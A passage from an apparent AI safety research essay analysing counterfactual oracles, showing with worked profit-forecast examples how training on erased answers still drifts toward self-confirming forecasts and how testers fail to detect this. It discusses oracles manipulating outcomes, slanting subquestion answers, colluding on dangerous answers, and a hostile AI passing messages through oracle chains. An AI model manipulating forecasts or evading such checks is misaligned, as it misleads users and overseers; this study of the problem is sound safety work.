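Arora and colleagues object that ordinary regret describes an impossible situation, in which the world reacts to the learner's actual moves even though the learner has made different ones. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also points out that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the learner's opponent adapts.

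A counterfactual oracle makes this situation possible, because in an erased episode it answers in secret while the world goes on reacting to its public answers. Ordinary regret therefore has a clear meaning for an oracle. It measures how much better the secret answers could have been in the world that the public answers produced.

Policy regret would be the better measure if we only wanted accurate forecasts, but training on it is dangerous. In the two-round example, it is lower for the calm forecast. Suppose instead that a healthy bank's balance is hard to predict, so that after a calm January forecast even the best February forecast has a loss of 1 half the time. The gloomy forecast ruins the bank, and its balance of zero is then easy to predict, for a loss of 0. The expected total loss is 0.5 after the calm forecast and 0 after the gloomy one, so policy regret is lower for the gloomy forecast.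 Ordinary regret is the same for both forecasts in either case, so training on it neither rewards nor penalises the oracle for ruining the bank.

Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against every world with an unlimited memory, such as one where depositors who leave never return. They show that if the world's memory covers only the last m rounds, a learner can achieve low policy regret by repeating one action for a block of rounds much longer than m, then making a single update based on its average loss over the block. For most of the block, no other action affects the loss, so the average is close to what it would have been if the learner had always taken that action.

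Applying the remedy to an oracle would mean keeping θ unchanged until the effects of earlier parameters had faded, and then judging θ by its average erased loss. That average approximates L(θ, θ), so choosing parameters by it would favour those whose forecasts make the world easier to predict, even though every loss came from an answer nobody had read.

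## Repeated profit forecasts for a company that earlier forecasts have changed

In the simulated economy of 26 companies, a forecast stops affecting a company once the company has reported the profit that the forecast influenced. In real companies, the effect can last longer. A good quarter pays for new staff and brings in customers who stay, so a forecast that raised profits in spring may still be raising them in autumn. We use the term "persistent state" for any feature of the world that carries the effect of one episode into later ones. In this section, we use our own example, which gives one company a persistent state and keeps the other rules of the simulation.

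### Where the forecasts settle

Every quarter the company has an unread profit b, the amount it will earn if nobody reads that quarter's forecast. Three rules describe what happens.

- If the forecast is erased, the company earns b.
- If people read a forecast x, the company earns 0.7b + 0.6x, as in the simulation.
- Next quarter's unread profit is (1 − ρ)b* + ρ × (this quarter's actual profit).

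Here b* is the company's base profit, which we set at 10 million dollars, and ρ, which ranges from 0 up to 1, measures how much of one quarter's profit carries over into the next. If nobody ever reads a forecast, the unread profit settles at b*, because (1 − ρ)b* + ρb* = b*. The no-answers target is therefore 10 million dollars, whatever ρ is.

Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the oracle first forecasts a profit of 10. People read the forecast, and the company earns 7 + 6 = 13. Half of that carries over, so the next unread profit is 5 + 6.5 = 11.5. The oracle learns this and forecasts 11.5, the company earns 14.95, and the unread profit after that is about 12.5. Each forecast exactly matches the single-erasure target.

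To find where this ends, write m for the average unread profit once it has stopped changing. An oracle trained only on erased episodes learns to forecast m. With probability ε its forecast is erased and the company earns m on average. Otherwise people read the forecast, and the company earns 0.7m + 0.6m = 1.3m on average. The average actual profit is therefore m × [ε + 1.3(1 − ε)], and the rule for the next quarter requires

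m = (1 − ρ)b* + ρ[ε + 1.3(1 − ε)]m.

Solving for m gives

m = (1 − ρ)b* / (1 − ρ[ε + 1.3(1 − ε)]).

At ε = 0.1 the square bracket equals 1.27.

| ρ | Forecast at which the oracle settles | Average profit when people read it | Excess of the forecast over the no-answers target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 13 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 13.7 | 17.8 | 3.7 |
| 0.7 | 27.0 | 35.1 | 17.0 |
| 0.75 | 52.6 | 68.4 | 42.6 |
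| 0.79 or more | no finite value | – | – |

The denominator reaches zero at ρ = 1/1.27, or about 0.79. At or above that value, forecasts and profits push each other up without limit. Neither the company's memory nor people's response to forecasts is enough to cause this alone. It happens because the oracle keeps updating its forecast to match a company that its last forecast has changed. If the oracle repeated one fixed number forever, profits would settle at a finite level for any ρ below 1.

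The direction of the drift depends on how strongly people respond. An honest forecast raises profits here because 0.7 and 0.6 add to more than 1. If people responded more weakly, and the company earned 0.7b + 0.2x, an honest forecast would lower profits, and at ρ = 0.7 the oracle would settle at 8.3. If the coefficients added to exactly 1, honest forecasts would leave the average unchanged.

Hiding more answers weakens the effect because fewer forecasts reach the public. But even if the draw hid half of all answers, the oracle would settle at 15.4 when ρ is 0.7.

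### Why more labels don't help

When ρ = 0.7, the oracle settles at 27.0, and its labels also average 27.0. The labels have a standard deviation of about 2 because the company earns less after a quarter in which the forecast was erased. A hundred labels are enough to estimate the average to within a few tenths. Ten thousand would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be close to 27.0 rather than 10.

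While the oracle is still learning, more labels move its forecast further from the no-answers target. For example, if an oracle starts at 10 and always forecasts the average of all its labels so far, its forecast on average passes 15 within about ten labels and 20 within a few hundred. After a thousand labels, it is still rising slowly towards 27. The oracle would have been closer to the target if it had been switched off after ten labels.

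Comparing forecasts with outcomes on a held-out set of erased episodes does not reveal the bias. The average error is zero because the test labels come from the same altered company as the training labels. Comparing forecasts with the profits that followed publication gives an error of 35.1 − 27.0 = 8.1, but a tester would expect an error of this kind from any counterfactual oracle. It measures how much the current forecast adds and does not include the 17 million that past forecasts have added to the unread profit.

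A more careful tester could find the memory if they sorted the erased episodes by whether people read the previous quarter's forecast. At ρ = 0.7, the labels average 27.6 when people read it and 21.9 when they did not. Without a persistent state, the two averages would be equal. But the second average requires two erased quarters in a row. At ε = 0.1, only one in a hundred pairs of consecutive quarters meets this condition, so a tester with a single company would wait about 25 years for the first one.

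As with the coin in the previous section, no update rewarded the oracle for causing this bias, because training on L(θ', θ) does not change the history that θ produced.

### Stable and optimal forecasts in a world with memory

The theory of performative prediction describes this drift well. The original version, by Perdomo and colleagues, assumes that the data depend only on the model now in use, so using the same model at two different times must produce the same data. The company does not fit this assumption, because its first published forecast of 10 leads to a profit of 13 and a second forecast of 10 leads to a higher profit.

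*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) extended the theory to such cases. It replaces the map from models to data with a transition map, d' = Tr(d; θ), which takes the current distribution of outcomes d and the model θ and returns the next distribution d'. If people's response is not too strong, using the same model repeatedly brings the distribution to a fixed point, where it stops changing. The data a model produces are now defined as its fixed-point distribution. A stable model is still the best one for the data it produces, and an optimal model still has the lowest loss when each model is scored on its own data.

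We can calculate both for the company by assuming that the oracle always publishes the same number and scoring that number on erased quarters. With ρ = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, this gives the following.

| Constant forecast | Average label | Mean squared error on erased quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 10.0 (no-answers target) | 13.9 | 15.1 |
| 24.0 (optimal) | 24.7 | 3.4 |
| 27.0 (stable) | 27.0 | 3.9 |

Training on erased episodes leads to the stable forecast of 27.0. Published forecasts of this size raise profits, and random erasures interrupt the rise, so profits fluctuate. A lower forecast reduces the fluctuations, which is why the optimal forecast is 24.0. An oracle that gave 24.0 would be deliberately lowering its forecasts to make profits more predictable, and training on erased episodes doesn't push it to do that. It also doesn't push the oracle towards the no-answers target of 10, which is the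 worst of the three forecasts by the only measure that erased quarters supply.

(An oracle that sees last quarter's profit can forecast the next unread profit exactly, as 3 + 0.7 × last quarter's profit. Its error is then zero, so no other forecasting rule can beat it on either definition. The company still ends up with an average unread profit of 27.0.)

For well-behaved losses, Perdomo and colleagues prove that all stable and optimal models lie close together if the data respond only weakly to the model, and Brown and colleagues prove a similar result for a world with memory. These results are more useful for getting accurate forecasts than for getting an oracle without influence, because stable and optimal models can be close to each other but far from what would have happened without any forecasts, as 24.0 and 27.0 are here.

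Memory also makes it harder for retraining to settle. Both papers measure the strength of the response by a sensitivity, written s here because ε already stands for erasure. It limits how far the data can move when the model moves by one unit or, in the version with memory, when the previous data move by one unit. For the squared loss, the original theory guarantees convergence if s is below 1. Brown and colleagues show that with memory the guarantee requires s to be below one half, using an example very close to our company. The next outcome is 1 + s × (the last outcome) + s × (the forecast), and the forecaster always repeats the last outcome. At s = 0.6, starting from an outcome of 1, the outcomes grow without bound, to 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and so on. If we delete the term for the last outcome, the same forecaster settles at 2.5.

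In our company, the next average unread profit is (1 − ρ)b* + 0.73ρ × (the previous average) + 0.54ρ × (the forecast). The exact limit for convergence is ρ = 0.79, where the coefficients 0.73ρ and 0.54ρ add up to 1. Brown and colleagues' theorem uses the larger coefficient for both terms, so it guarantees convergence only for ρ up to about 0.68.

They also simulated a bank that scores loan applicants, starting from credit records of 18,357 people. The applicants adjust their records to get better scores. A third of them react to the current scoring model, a third to the previous one, and a third to the one before that. Except when applicants responded most strongly, the bank's accuracy was high long before the model stopped changing. A tester who watched only the accuracy would have thought too early that the process had finished.

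Research from 2026 mostly confirms that learners of this kind tend to become stable, under increasingly weak conditions. Unlike Brown and colleagues' result, Farina and Perdomo's theorem from the previous section sets no limit on how strongly the data respond. But it requires a bounded loss, so it doesn't cover the runaway company, whose errors can grow without limit. The theorem applies again if profits have a ceiling, but the stable forecast can still be far above the company's base profit. For example, if ρ is 0.9, the base profit is 10 and the company can never earn more than 1,000, the oracle settles at about 890, which is stable in Farina and Perdomo's sense.

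Farina and Perdomo's *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) reports that Moritz Hardt has refined the analysis of retraining with memory by splitting the data's response into a part that predictions influence and a part that they don't. Retraining then converges to "stable signals" in the data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) extends this kind of result to retraining language models. Farina and Perdomo leave open, in both of their papers, the question of when stable and optimal models coincide.

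*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies learners that see outcomes only for some cases, such as those they accepted. It shows that retraining on those outcomes alone can mislead the learner and remove the guarantee that it reaches a stable model. A counterfactual oracle also sees only some outcomes, but it avoids this problem because they are chosen at random, independently of its answers. Its labels are therefore a fair sample of the profits the company would make if each forecast went unread. But earlier forecasts have changed all of those profits, including the ones outside the sample.

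### Erasing several answers in a row

One hidden answer leaves the influence of earlier answers in place, so a natural repair is to hide several in a row and train only on the last. While the oracle is silent, the company earns its unread profit, and the gap between that profit and the base shrinks each quarter:

next b − b* = ρ(b − b*).

At ρ = 0.7, a company's unread profit of 27.0 in the first quarter falls to 21.9, 18.3, 15.8, 14.1 and 12.9 over the next five. The sixth-quarter label exceeds the no-answers target by 2.9 instead of 17.0.

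The full benefit is larger, because an oracle trained on lower labels publishes lower forecasts, and these do less to the company between blocks. Suppose that the oracle gives one constant forecast x, that each block hides k answers, and that blocks are rare enough for the company to recover from one before the next begins. Write m₀ for the unread profit at the start of a block. The rules for the company give

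m₀ − b* = 0.6ρ(x − b*/2) / (1 − 0.7ρ),

and training on the last label of each block gives

x − b* = ρ^(k−1) × (m₀ − b*).

Solving the two equations together gives the forecasts below.

| Answers hidden in each block | Settled forecast, ρ = 0.5 | Settled forecast, ρ = 0.7 | Settled forecast, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3 | 33.3 | no finite value |
| 2 | 11.5 | 16.8 | no finite value |
| 6 | 10.1 | 10.8 | 41.2 |
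| 10 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 16.5 |

The first row is higher than the earlier figures of 13.7 and 27.0 because rare blocks hide fewer answers than an erasure rate of 10%. Blocks work well if they are long compared with the company's memory. They even prevent runaway profits at the company with ρ = 0.9.

Independent draws will almost never produce such blocks. At ε = 0.1, the chance that any given six quarters in a row are all erased is one in a million, and a million quarters is 250,000 years. The mechanism therefore has to draw whole blocks, so that one random event hides six answers together. If users give up a tenth of their answers, a thousand questions yield about 100 labels with single erasures but only about 17 with blocks of six. Blocks also leave users without forecasts for a year and a half at a time.

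The calculation assumes that the oracle can't see recent profits. If it can, blocks don't help. An oracle that sees last quarter's profit learns the rule 3 + 0.7 × last quarter's profit, which holds in every quarter, including the sixth quarter of a block. Outside the blocks, it applies the rule to profits that its forecasts have inflated, and its forecasts drift back to 33.3. Its designers could ask for the sixth quarter's profit before the block is drawn, when the oracle can't see any later profits, but then the label would arrive a year and a half after the answer.

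The block has to be silent because waiting alone does not remove the oracle's influence. Brown and colleagues study Delayed RRM (repeated risk minimisation), which keeps publishing the same model until the data have almost stopped changing and only then retrains. If the oracle followed this method with ordinary erasures at ε = 0.1, starting from 10, its forecasts would be 10, 13.9, 16.9 and 19.2, again approaching 27.0. The effects of old models fade during the delay, but the effects of the current model build up.

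Two further limits apply to any block. First, people who are used to an oracle may react when its forecasts stop, perhaps by paying analysts for forecasts, and their company then differs from one that never had an oracle. Second, some effects don't fade. For example, the depositors who left the bank after its gloomy forecast in January moved their money permanently. In our company, a permanent effect corresponds to ρ = 1, where the gap stays the same size however many answers the mechanism hides.

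### Erasing answers only in a model

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, by Koen Holtman, describes an oracle that works without real erasures. The oracle records how the world changes from one moment to the next and what it displayed each time, and it learns a predictive model from that record. To answer a question, it simulates a future that starts from the present state of the real world, but in which people see a blank screen whatever the oracle answers. Holtman calls this simulation a planning world. The oracle picks the answer that best matches the outcome in the planning world and displays it to real people. Picking an answer that would influence them can't improve the match, because nobody in the planning world reads it.

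Armstrong reached a similar position by starting from prediction. His oracle receives the history so far, including its own earlier answers and a mark for every erasure, and forecasts the next observation on the assumption that an erasure comes next. An oracle with a causal model of the world doesn't need the marks, because it can condition on erasure within the model.

Both designs remove the influence of the current answer by construction, but not the influence of earlier answers. In Armstrong's version, the forecast depends on a history that includes those answers and their consequences. In Holtman's, the planning world starts from a present state that includes them. If last quarter's forecast brought the company new customers, the simulated company has them too. A perfect model's forecast for the coming quarter would be the single-erasure target.

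With this design the company would drift further, because erasures inside a model don't give it the occasional quarter without a forecast that real erasures did. Since people read every answer, ε is 0 in the formula, and at ρ = 0.7 the forecast settles at 33.3 instead of 27.0. Once ρ reaches 0.77, profits grow without limit.

Armstrong suggested that his kind of oracle could also measure how manipulative its forecasts are by comparing its predictions with and without the erasure. For the company that settled at 27.0, this comparison would give the 8.1 that the current forecast adds but miss the 17.0 that earlier forecasts had added, as the tester did.

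A major advantage of simulating a block of erasures in a model is that users don't have to go without real forecasts. Holtman's example concerns the state of the world two steps ahead, with a blank screen throughout, but a user could ask about twenty steps. Starting from the company's settled profit of 33.3, twenty simulated quarters of blank screens bring the profit down to 10.03. Whether the real company would behave like that depends on the model's training data.

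Holtman points out the difficulty himself. In the planning world the screen is always blank, but blank screens never occur naturally in the record. The company shows how serious this can be. If the oracle always forecasts the unread profit correctly, then x equals b in every entry, and every profit equals 1.3b. The true rule, 0.7b + 0.6x, fits this record perfectly. So does the rule that the company earns 1.3b whatever the forecast. A model that adopted the second rule would predict 1.3b behind a blank screen, where the true figure is b. The oracle would publish 1.3b, and the company would then earn 1.48b. If the model went on crediting the company itself with each increase, the forecasts would climb to 1.75b, which is the self-confirming forecast that the design exists to avoid. (A learner that kept its old records could notice that the rule had changed when the forecasts did.)

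Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that this problem is general. If a fixed rule turns the facts of a case into a prediction, even a record of every prediction isn't enough to separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the facts. One of their remedies is to add randomness to the predictions, which random erasure does for an oracle. Holtman describes the real erasures of the original design as a kind of exploration. He also suggests using evidence from earlier moments when people were reading the answer to an unrelated question, since that answer told them as little about the present question as a blank screen would.

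The best repair for our company combines the two designs. Real erasures, made one at a time, show what the company earns in a quarter when nobody reads the forecast, and a model uses them to predict its profit after many such quarters in a row. Without noise, two labels are enough to fit the model. Suppose the company earned 35.1 last quarter, then 27.6 and 22.3 in two quarters whose forecasts were erased. A straight line through these two steps gives the rule that each quarter's profit is 3 + 0.7 × the previous quarter's profit. The only profit that this rule leaves unchanged is 10, the no-answers target. The oracle has found this target even though earlier forecasts affected the company in every quarter, and without hiding more answers than before.

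This works because only last quarter's profit, which is published, carries over from one quarter to the next. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that predictions don't change the facts from which later predictions start, but here they do. The damage is limited in this case because the record shows how last quarter's profit has changed. In a real economy, customers' loyalty and competitors' plans would also carry over, and no record would list everything that does.

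Suppose early forecasts permanently raised the company's base from 10 to 15, for instance by helping it buy a rival. Every later entry in the record would fit a company whose base had always been 15. The model would learn a base of 15, and the profit would never fall below that, however many blank screens were simulated.

A user could try to correct the starting state by hand. Holtman describes editing the planning world's initial list of objects for other purposes, such as putting a protective barrier around the system's computer in the simulated world. But to remove the influence of old forecasts this way, someone would have to know what the company would look like without them, which is what the users were asking the oracle.

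Accounts from before the oracle's first forecast would show the old base of 10. They are the only data that show the no-answers target directly, but they go out of date. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, note that in earlier models with memory, the history of predictions determines everything, so those models leave out change from outside, which their own model includes. If the company's market has also grown since the oracle started, an analyst who finds a base of 15 today and 10 in the old accounts can't tell from these two numbers how much of the difference the forecasts caused.

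## Ten daily forecasts of one quarterly profit: outcomes that take time to resolve

In the previous section, old forecasts had changed the company before the oracle answered. Later forecasts can also change an outcome after the oracle has answered. Suppose that on Monday the random draw hides a forecast of this quarter's profit. The automatic system stores the forecast and waits three months for the accounts. On Tuesday investors read a new forecast of the same profit and act on it. When the accounts come out, the system scores Monday's forecast against a profit that Tuesday's forecast influenced.

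The resolution delay is the time between an answer and the outcome that settles it. Locking the hidden answer away, as Wei Dai proposed, doesn't stop other answers from affecting its label during this delay. Their influence would bias the labels even if nothing carried over from one quarter to the next.

*Contest* forbids further questions until an episode ends, which would prevent this. But asking an oracle about quarterly figures every day would break that rule almost every time the draw hid an answer.

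### Ten forecasts, one profit

Take a company that earns 10 million dollars in any quarter when nobody reads a forecast. On each of ten days the oracle forecasts this quarter's profit, and each day a separate draw hides the forecast with probability 0.1. For simplicity, the oracle gives the same forecast x every day. If people read all ten forecasts, the company earns 7 + 0.6x, as in the simulated economy of 26 companies. If they read only some, we assume that the effect is proportional to the share s that they read:

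profit = 10 + s(0.6x − 3).

Now consider one hidden forecast. People read each of the other nine with probability 0.9, so on average they read 8.1 of the ten, and s averages 0.81. The oracle settles where its forecast equals its average label:

x = 10 + 0.81(0.6x − 3), so x = 7.57/0.514 ≈ 14.7.

This is about 1.47 times the unread profit. If people read every forecast and the oracle learned from the results, it would settle at the self-confirming forecast of 17.5, or 1.75 times the unread profit. Erasure removes only a little over a third of the excess over the unread profit. An oracle that starts with the correct forecast of 10 gets labels that average 12.4. When it forecasts 12.4, its labels average 13.6, and when it forecasts 13.6, they average 14.2.

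The labels are still right on average for the single-erasure target, in which the other nine forecasts reach the public as usual. The no-answers target is 10, and it enters the training data only in a quarter when the draw hides all ten forecasts. The chance of that is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, so at four quarters a year the average wait would be 2.5 billion years.

The bias grows with the number of forecasts that bear on the same profit.

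| Forecasts of one profit | Average share read when one is hidden | Settled forecast | Average profit when people read that forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 11.8 | 13.9 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 0.6 |
| 90 | 0.89 | 15.7 | 15.8 | 0.1 |

The last column could mislead a tester. In the simulated economy, a persistent error in the published forecasts was a sign that the design was working. Here that error shrinks as the bias grows, because hiding one forecast out of ninety hardly changes what the public knows. The published forecasts look more accurate only because they approach the self-confirming forecast.

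An ordinary update doesn't reward the oracle for this bias, because the update treats the recorded profit as fixed. An oracle that planned all ten forecasts together could use the published ones to make the profit easier to predict, but in this company it would gain almost nothing. Forecasting 14.6 instead of 14.7 would cut its mean squared error on hidden forecasts from 0.276 to 0.273. It could gain much more in a case like Heitzig's startup, where several different forecasts would come true if published and some of the resulting outcomes are easier to predict than others.

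Commenters on *Contest* debated a similar case. One entrant proposed that after an erasure a person should work out the answer, asking the oracle subquestions if they wished. The person's answer would be the label for the oracle's hidden answer. Wei Dai worried that the oracle might slant its answers to the subquestions to make the person's final answer easier to predict. Another participant replied that an oracle that cares only about its score on the current question has no reason to do so, and that an oracle with broader concerns is a problem in any case.

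Dai then distinguished separate questions from overlapping ones, which also matters for the company. If each question resolves before the next is asked, manipulation can change which questions the oracle gets later, but it can't improve the score on any given question. Manipulation can improve that score if the oracle answers further questions before an earlier one has resolved. An oracle might therefore be safe with separate questions but unsafe with overlapping ones, for example if it tries to do well on a fixed set of questions rather than only on the current one.

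### What silence costs

The simplest fix for the ten forecasts is a single draw that hides all of them or none, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's reward for several questions. If the draw hides the forecasts for one quarter in ten, the labels are exactly 10, and people can still read 90% of the forecasts. But the oracle then learns from only one profit every two and a half years, on average.

This works because all ten forecasts resolve on the same day. Suppose instead that people ask every day for a share price 90 days ahead. A hidden block of answers has to end at some point, and the outcomes of its last answers will still be unresolved when people start reading forecasts again.

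The obvious fix for such questions is that, after an erasure, nobody asks the oracle anything until the hidden answer's outcome is known. A sample entry in *Contest* that asks for Google's share price a month ahead includes this rule. If the programmers don't see the answer, they don't ask this or any other oracle again for a month.

A commenter there proposed a general version because of a different worry, that a hostile AI in the distant future could send messages back through a chain of oracles, each predicting what people would later learn from the next. Whenever an oracle that forecasts N days ahead had an erasure, people would stop using oracles for N days. Otherwise, they could use oracles as often as they liked. "Erasure insurance" would compensate the clients when an erasure occurred.

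To calculate the cost, suppose people ask one question a day and each outcome takes 90 days. The oracle answers every day until the draw hides an answer, which takes 1/ε days on average, counting the day of the erasure. People can read the answers from all of those days except the last. Then come 90 days of silence, and the cycle starts again. The share of days on which people get an answer is therefore

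(1/ε − 1) / (1/ε + 90).

At ε = 0.01 this is 99/190, or about 52%. At ε = 0.1 it is 9/100, or 9%.

| ε | Days with a readable answer | Labels per year with silence | Labels per year without silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 92% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 52% | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 3.7 | 37 |

Without silence, raising ε tenfold gives users ten times as many labels. With silence, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 less than doubles the labels, and users lose more than four fifths of their answers. No value of ε gives more than about four labels a year, because each label takes 91 days. This delay causes most of the loss. If outcomes took a week, users would get an answer on about 93% of days at ε = 0.01.

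The oracle is also silent more often when people ask it more questions. If they ask ten questions a day at ε = 0.01, about one day in ten has an erasure, and the oracle is silent about as often as with one question a day at ε = 0.1. People can therefore use oracles "as often as we want", as the commenter puts it, only until the next erasure, which comes sooner the more they ask.

Even this much silence doesn't remove all the bias, because it begins only after the erasure. If the company's users stop asking for the rest of the quarter once the draw has hidden a forecast, they have still read all the earlier forecasts of the same profit. In quarters with an erasure, people read 3.6 of the ten forecasts on average, and the oracle settles at 11.4. That is much closer to 10 than 14.7 is, but a clean label requires that people read no forecasts of that profit before or after the hidden one.

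The users could also shorten the wait. *Contest* requires entrants to fix each episode's length and produce a score by its end, using an estimate if necessary. The users could score each forecast after one day against an analyst's latest estimate of the profit. Fewer answers would then come between the forecast and its label. But the oracle would learn to predict the analyst's estimates, and the analyst may have read its earlier forecasts.

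### Learning from feedback that arrives late

Delayed labels are also a problem for learners that have no influence on the world. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) study the most extreme case, where the delays have no upper limit, in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. They wanted a learner that could see many smaller computations and then predict the results of ones too large to run, such as where a ball ends up in a huge simulated environment. The larger the computation, the longer the learner waits to find out whether its prediction was right.

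In the model, the environment produces a series of outcomes and a series of observations, and each observation reveals finitely many of the outcomes. The learner can consult a possibly infinite list of forecasters and has to work out which to follow. An obvious method is to add up each forecaster's losses and favour those with the lowest totals.

They use an environment made of fair coins to show why this fails. The forecasters predict the first coin once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times and so on. They make all their predictions about a coin before seeing how it landed. The best forecast is always a 50% chance of heads, which has a squared loss of 0.25. A "gambler" always forecasts heads with certainty, so its loss is 0 if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails.

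After three coins there have been 111 predictions, and the honest forecaster's total loss is 27.75. The gambler's total is at most 11 if the third coin lands heads and at least 100 if it lands tails. Each new coin accounts for about nine tenths of all the predictions so far, so the latest toss alone determines which total is lower, and the two totals keep changing places forever. If the list also contains a gambler who always forecasts tails, no learner can guarantee that its average regret goes to zero.

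Giving later predictions less weight could make each coin count about equally. Garrabrant and colleagues reject this because the right weights depend on how fast the delays grow, and any particular choice would fail in an environment where they grow faster.

Their own algorithm, EvOp (for "eventually optimal predictor"), limits which feedback counts. To compare two forecasters, it finds a prediction on which they clearly disagree and waits until the outcome is known. It ignores every prediction they make in the meantime, and then looks for their next disagreement. Each prediction it counts therefore came after the feedback on the previous one. EvOp adds up the differences in loss over these predictions, with a small allowance in favour of the forecaster it is judging. It then follows the forecaster whose worst comparison with any rival is best. (Forecasters further down the list start with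 a handicap, which lets the algorithm search an infinite list in finite time.)

With the coins, each toss now counts once. The gambler loses 0.5 per coin on average and the honest forecaster 0.25, so after 100 coins the honest forecaster should be ahead by about 25. But getting through 100 coins takes more than 10⁹⁹ predictions.

The main theorem is that EvOp's losses on a series of outcomes converge to those of any forecaster on the list that makes the best possible predictions for that series, given the observations so far. The theorem doesn't apply if every forecaster on the list is flawed, even if some are much better than others. A second theorem limits how long convergence can take, but the limit is so loose that Garrabrant and colleagues say calling it "weak" is an understatement.

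More practical methods exist for learners that adjust their parameters step by step. *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) extends its methods to unbounded delays when there is only one learner, which has access to the exact delay of each piece of feedback and can adjust the size of its updates accordingly.

EvOp assumes that a learner's predictions do not affect the outcomes. It models the environment as a fixed probability distribution over outcomes and observations, independent of the predictions. The main theorem also requires that every outcome the good forecaster predicts is eventually revealed, but a counterfactual oracle never learns what would have happened if a published forecast had gone unread.

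When the draw hides two forecasts of the same profit, both get the same label, just as many predictions share one toss in the coin example. The oracle could learn from only the first hidden forecast in each quarter, in the style of EvOp. This would avoid counting the same profit twice, but it would make the bias slightly worse, because people must have read every forecast before the first hidden one. The average share read would rise from 0.81 to about 0.85, and the oracle would settle at 15.2 instead of 14.7.

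EvOp does not use feedback while it waits, but it keeps making predictions. If readers act on an oracle's answers, the answers published during the wait cause the problem, whether or not the oracle later trains on them.

### Oracles in sequence

An entry in *Contest* by the contributor sandfort uses the fact that most answers never need a score. It concerns low-bandwidth oracles, which must choose their answers from a short list that their users consider safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss splitting a question with 1,024 possible answers between two such oracles, each of which supplies half of the answer by choosing from 32 options. They consider this safe only if the users can score the first oracle before running the second, because otherwise the two oracles might collude on a dangerous combination. If each score took a year, ten pieces of advice would take ten years.

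In sandfort's version, each low-bandwidth oracle is also a counterfactual oracle. Suppose the users want advice on how to build a better processor. They ask a series of oracles, each of which chooses one item from its list. If an answer is not erased, the users read it and can run the next oracle immediately. At the first erasure they stop, build a processor with the advice they have, and use its performance for the score. With ten oracles, the users read all ten answers 90% of the time at ε = 0.01 and 35% of the time at ε = 0.1.

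To score a hidden answer, the users pick an item from the list at random and try it. If it matches the oracle's answer, the oracle's reward is the measured result. Otherwise, the reward is minus infinity. Taken literally, this rule gives every answer an expected reward of minus infinity whenever the list has more than one item, so good answers score no better than bad ones. The scheme works if the reward for a mismatch is zero and all the measured results are positive. Even then, with 32 options, only one erasure in 32 produces a match on average.

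The proposal allows an outcome to take any amount of time, as long as no more than one is unresolved at once. When people read an oracle's answer, its reward is zero, so there is no outcome to wait for. Only a hidden answer's outcome can be pending, and the series stops once an answer is hidden, so no later answer can affect that outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke likewise allow users to run one counterfactual oracle after another as long as there has been no erasure.

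This protection lasts only if people don't start a new series before the processor is finished. If they wait, the earlier calculation applies. With one question a day, ε = 0.01 and a year to build and test a processor, they would get an answer on 99 days out of every 465, or about 21%. The loss is smaller for a single project, since its users would stop at most once.

Earlier answers affect the label. If the draw hides the eighth answer, the users still build the processor with the advice from the first seven, which they have read. They want this here because they are asking what to add to that advice. The single-erasure target is therefore the useful one, since the no-answers target would describe a processor built without any of the advice.

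In another entry, sandfort delays the answer instead. The oracle chooses a message and a time to deliver it, for example a warning to stop a research programme when its results are about to become useless or dangerous. If an erasure occurs, the message never arrives. At the end of the episode, the users enter the message they wish they had received and the time they wish it had arrived. The oracle's loss increases with the difference between its chosen time and theirs.

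Until delivery, an erasure makes no difference to the world, because people have heard nothing either way. Users don't learn of an erasure until the episode ends, so they can't react by asking another oracle. A single alert can therefore wait months for its label without other answers from the same oracle affecting that label, but users get only one message per episode.

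## Several oracles that forecast the same outcome

The ten daily forecasts in the previous section came from one oracle, so its owner could hide all of them with a single draw. But an owner can't hide a competitor's forecasts. If two oracles forecast the same profit, people may read one forecast while the other is stored unread until its label is available.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's warning about second oracles, mentioned in the first section, covers the simplest case. If users who can't read oracle A's answer ask oracle B instead, A learns to forecast a world in which people may read B's answer.

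The company from the previous section earns 10 million dollars if nobody reads a forecast and 7 + 0.6x million if everyone reads a forecast of x million. Each oracle has an erasure probability of 0.1, and users ask B only when A's answer is hidden. B gets a label only when both answers are hidden, so it learns to forecast 10. When A's answer is hidden, users read B's forecast nine times in ten, and the company earns 13. Otherwise B's answer is hidden too, and the company earns 10. A's labels therefore average 12.7. Users want the forecast that B gives, but they read A's nine times in ten.

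If users can also ask an oracle C, A's forecast settles at 14.4. If they keep asking new oracles until they get an answer, someone always reads a forecast, and all the oracles' forecasts settle at the self-confirming 17.5. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the first oracle as anticipating the second question, but a trained oracle doesn't need to, because its labels already include the effect.

*Contest* generally forbids using other oracles on the same problem, and an entrant who wants to run several has to explain why that would work. A contest organiser can impose this rule, but competing companies may not know what questions their rivals' customers are asking.

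### Separate owners, separate draws

A comment under Wei Dai's post imagines several groups that each build a counterfactual oracle to predict the stock market. Each group makes its own random draws to decide when to hide its oracle's answer, so people are still reading the other oracles when one answer is hidden. The commenter argued that the oracles would learn from one another and eventually make manipulative predictions, unless their owners agreed to use the same random numbers in the same way. Dai vaguely agreed but asked for a specific example, and the commenter admitted not having much of a model.

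The company provides one. Suppose that two oracles each have half the audience, and that each half responds only to the forecast it reads. When the draw hides A's forecast, B's reaches its half of the audience with probability 0.9, so on average 45% of the audience reads a forecast. If both oracles forecast x, A's labels average 10 + 0.45(0.6x − 3), and the oracles settle where

x = 8.65/0.73 ≈ 11.8.

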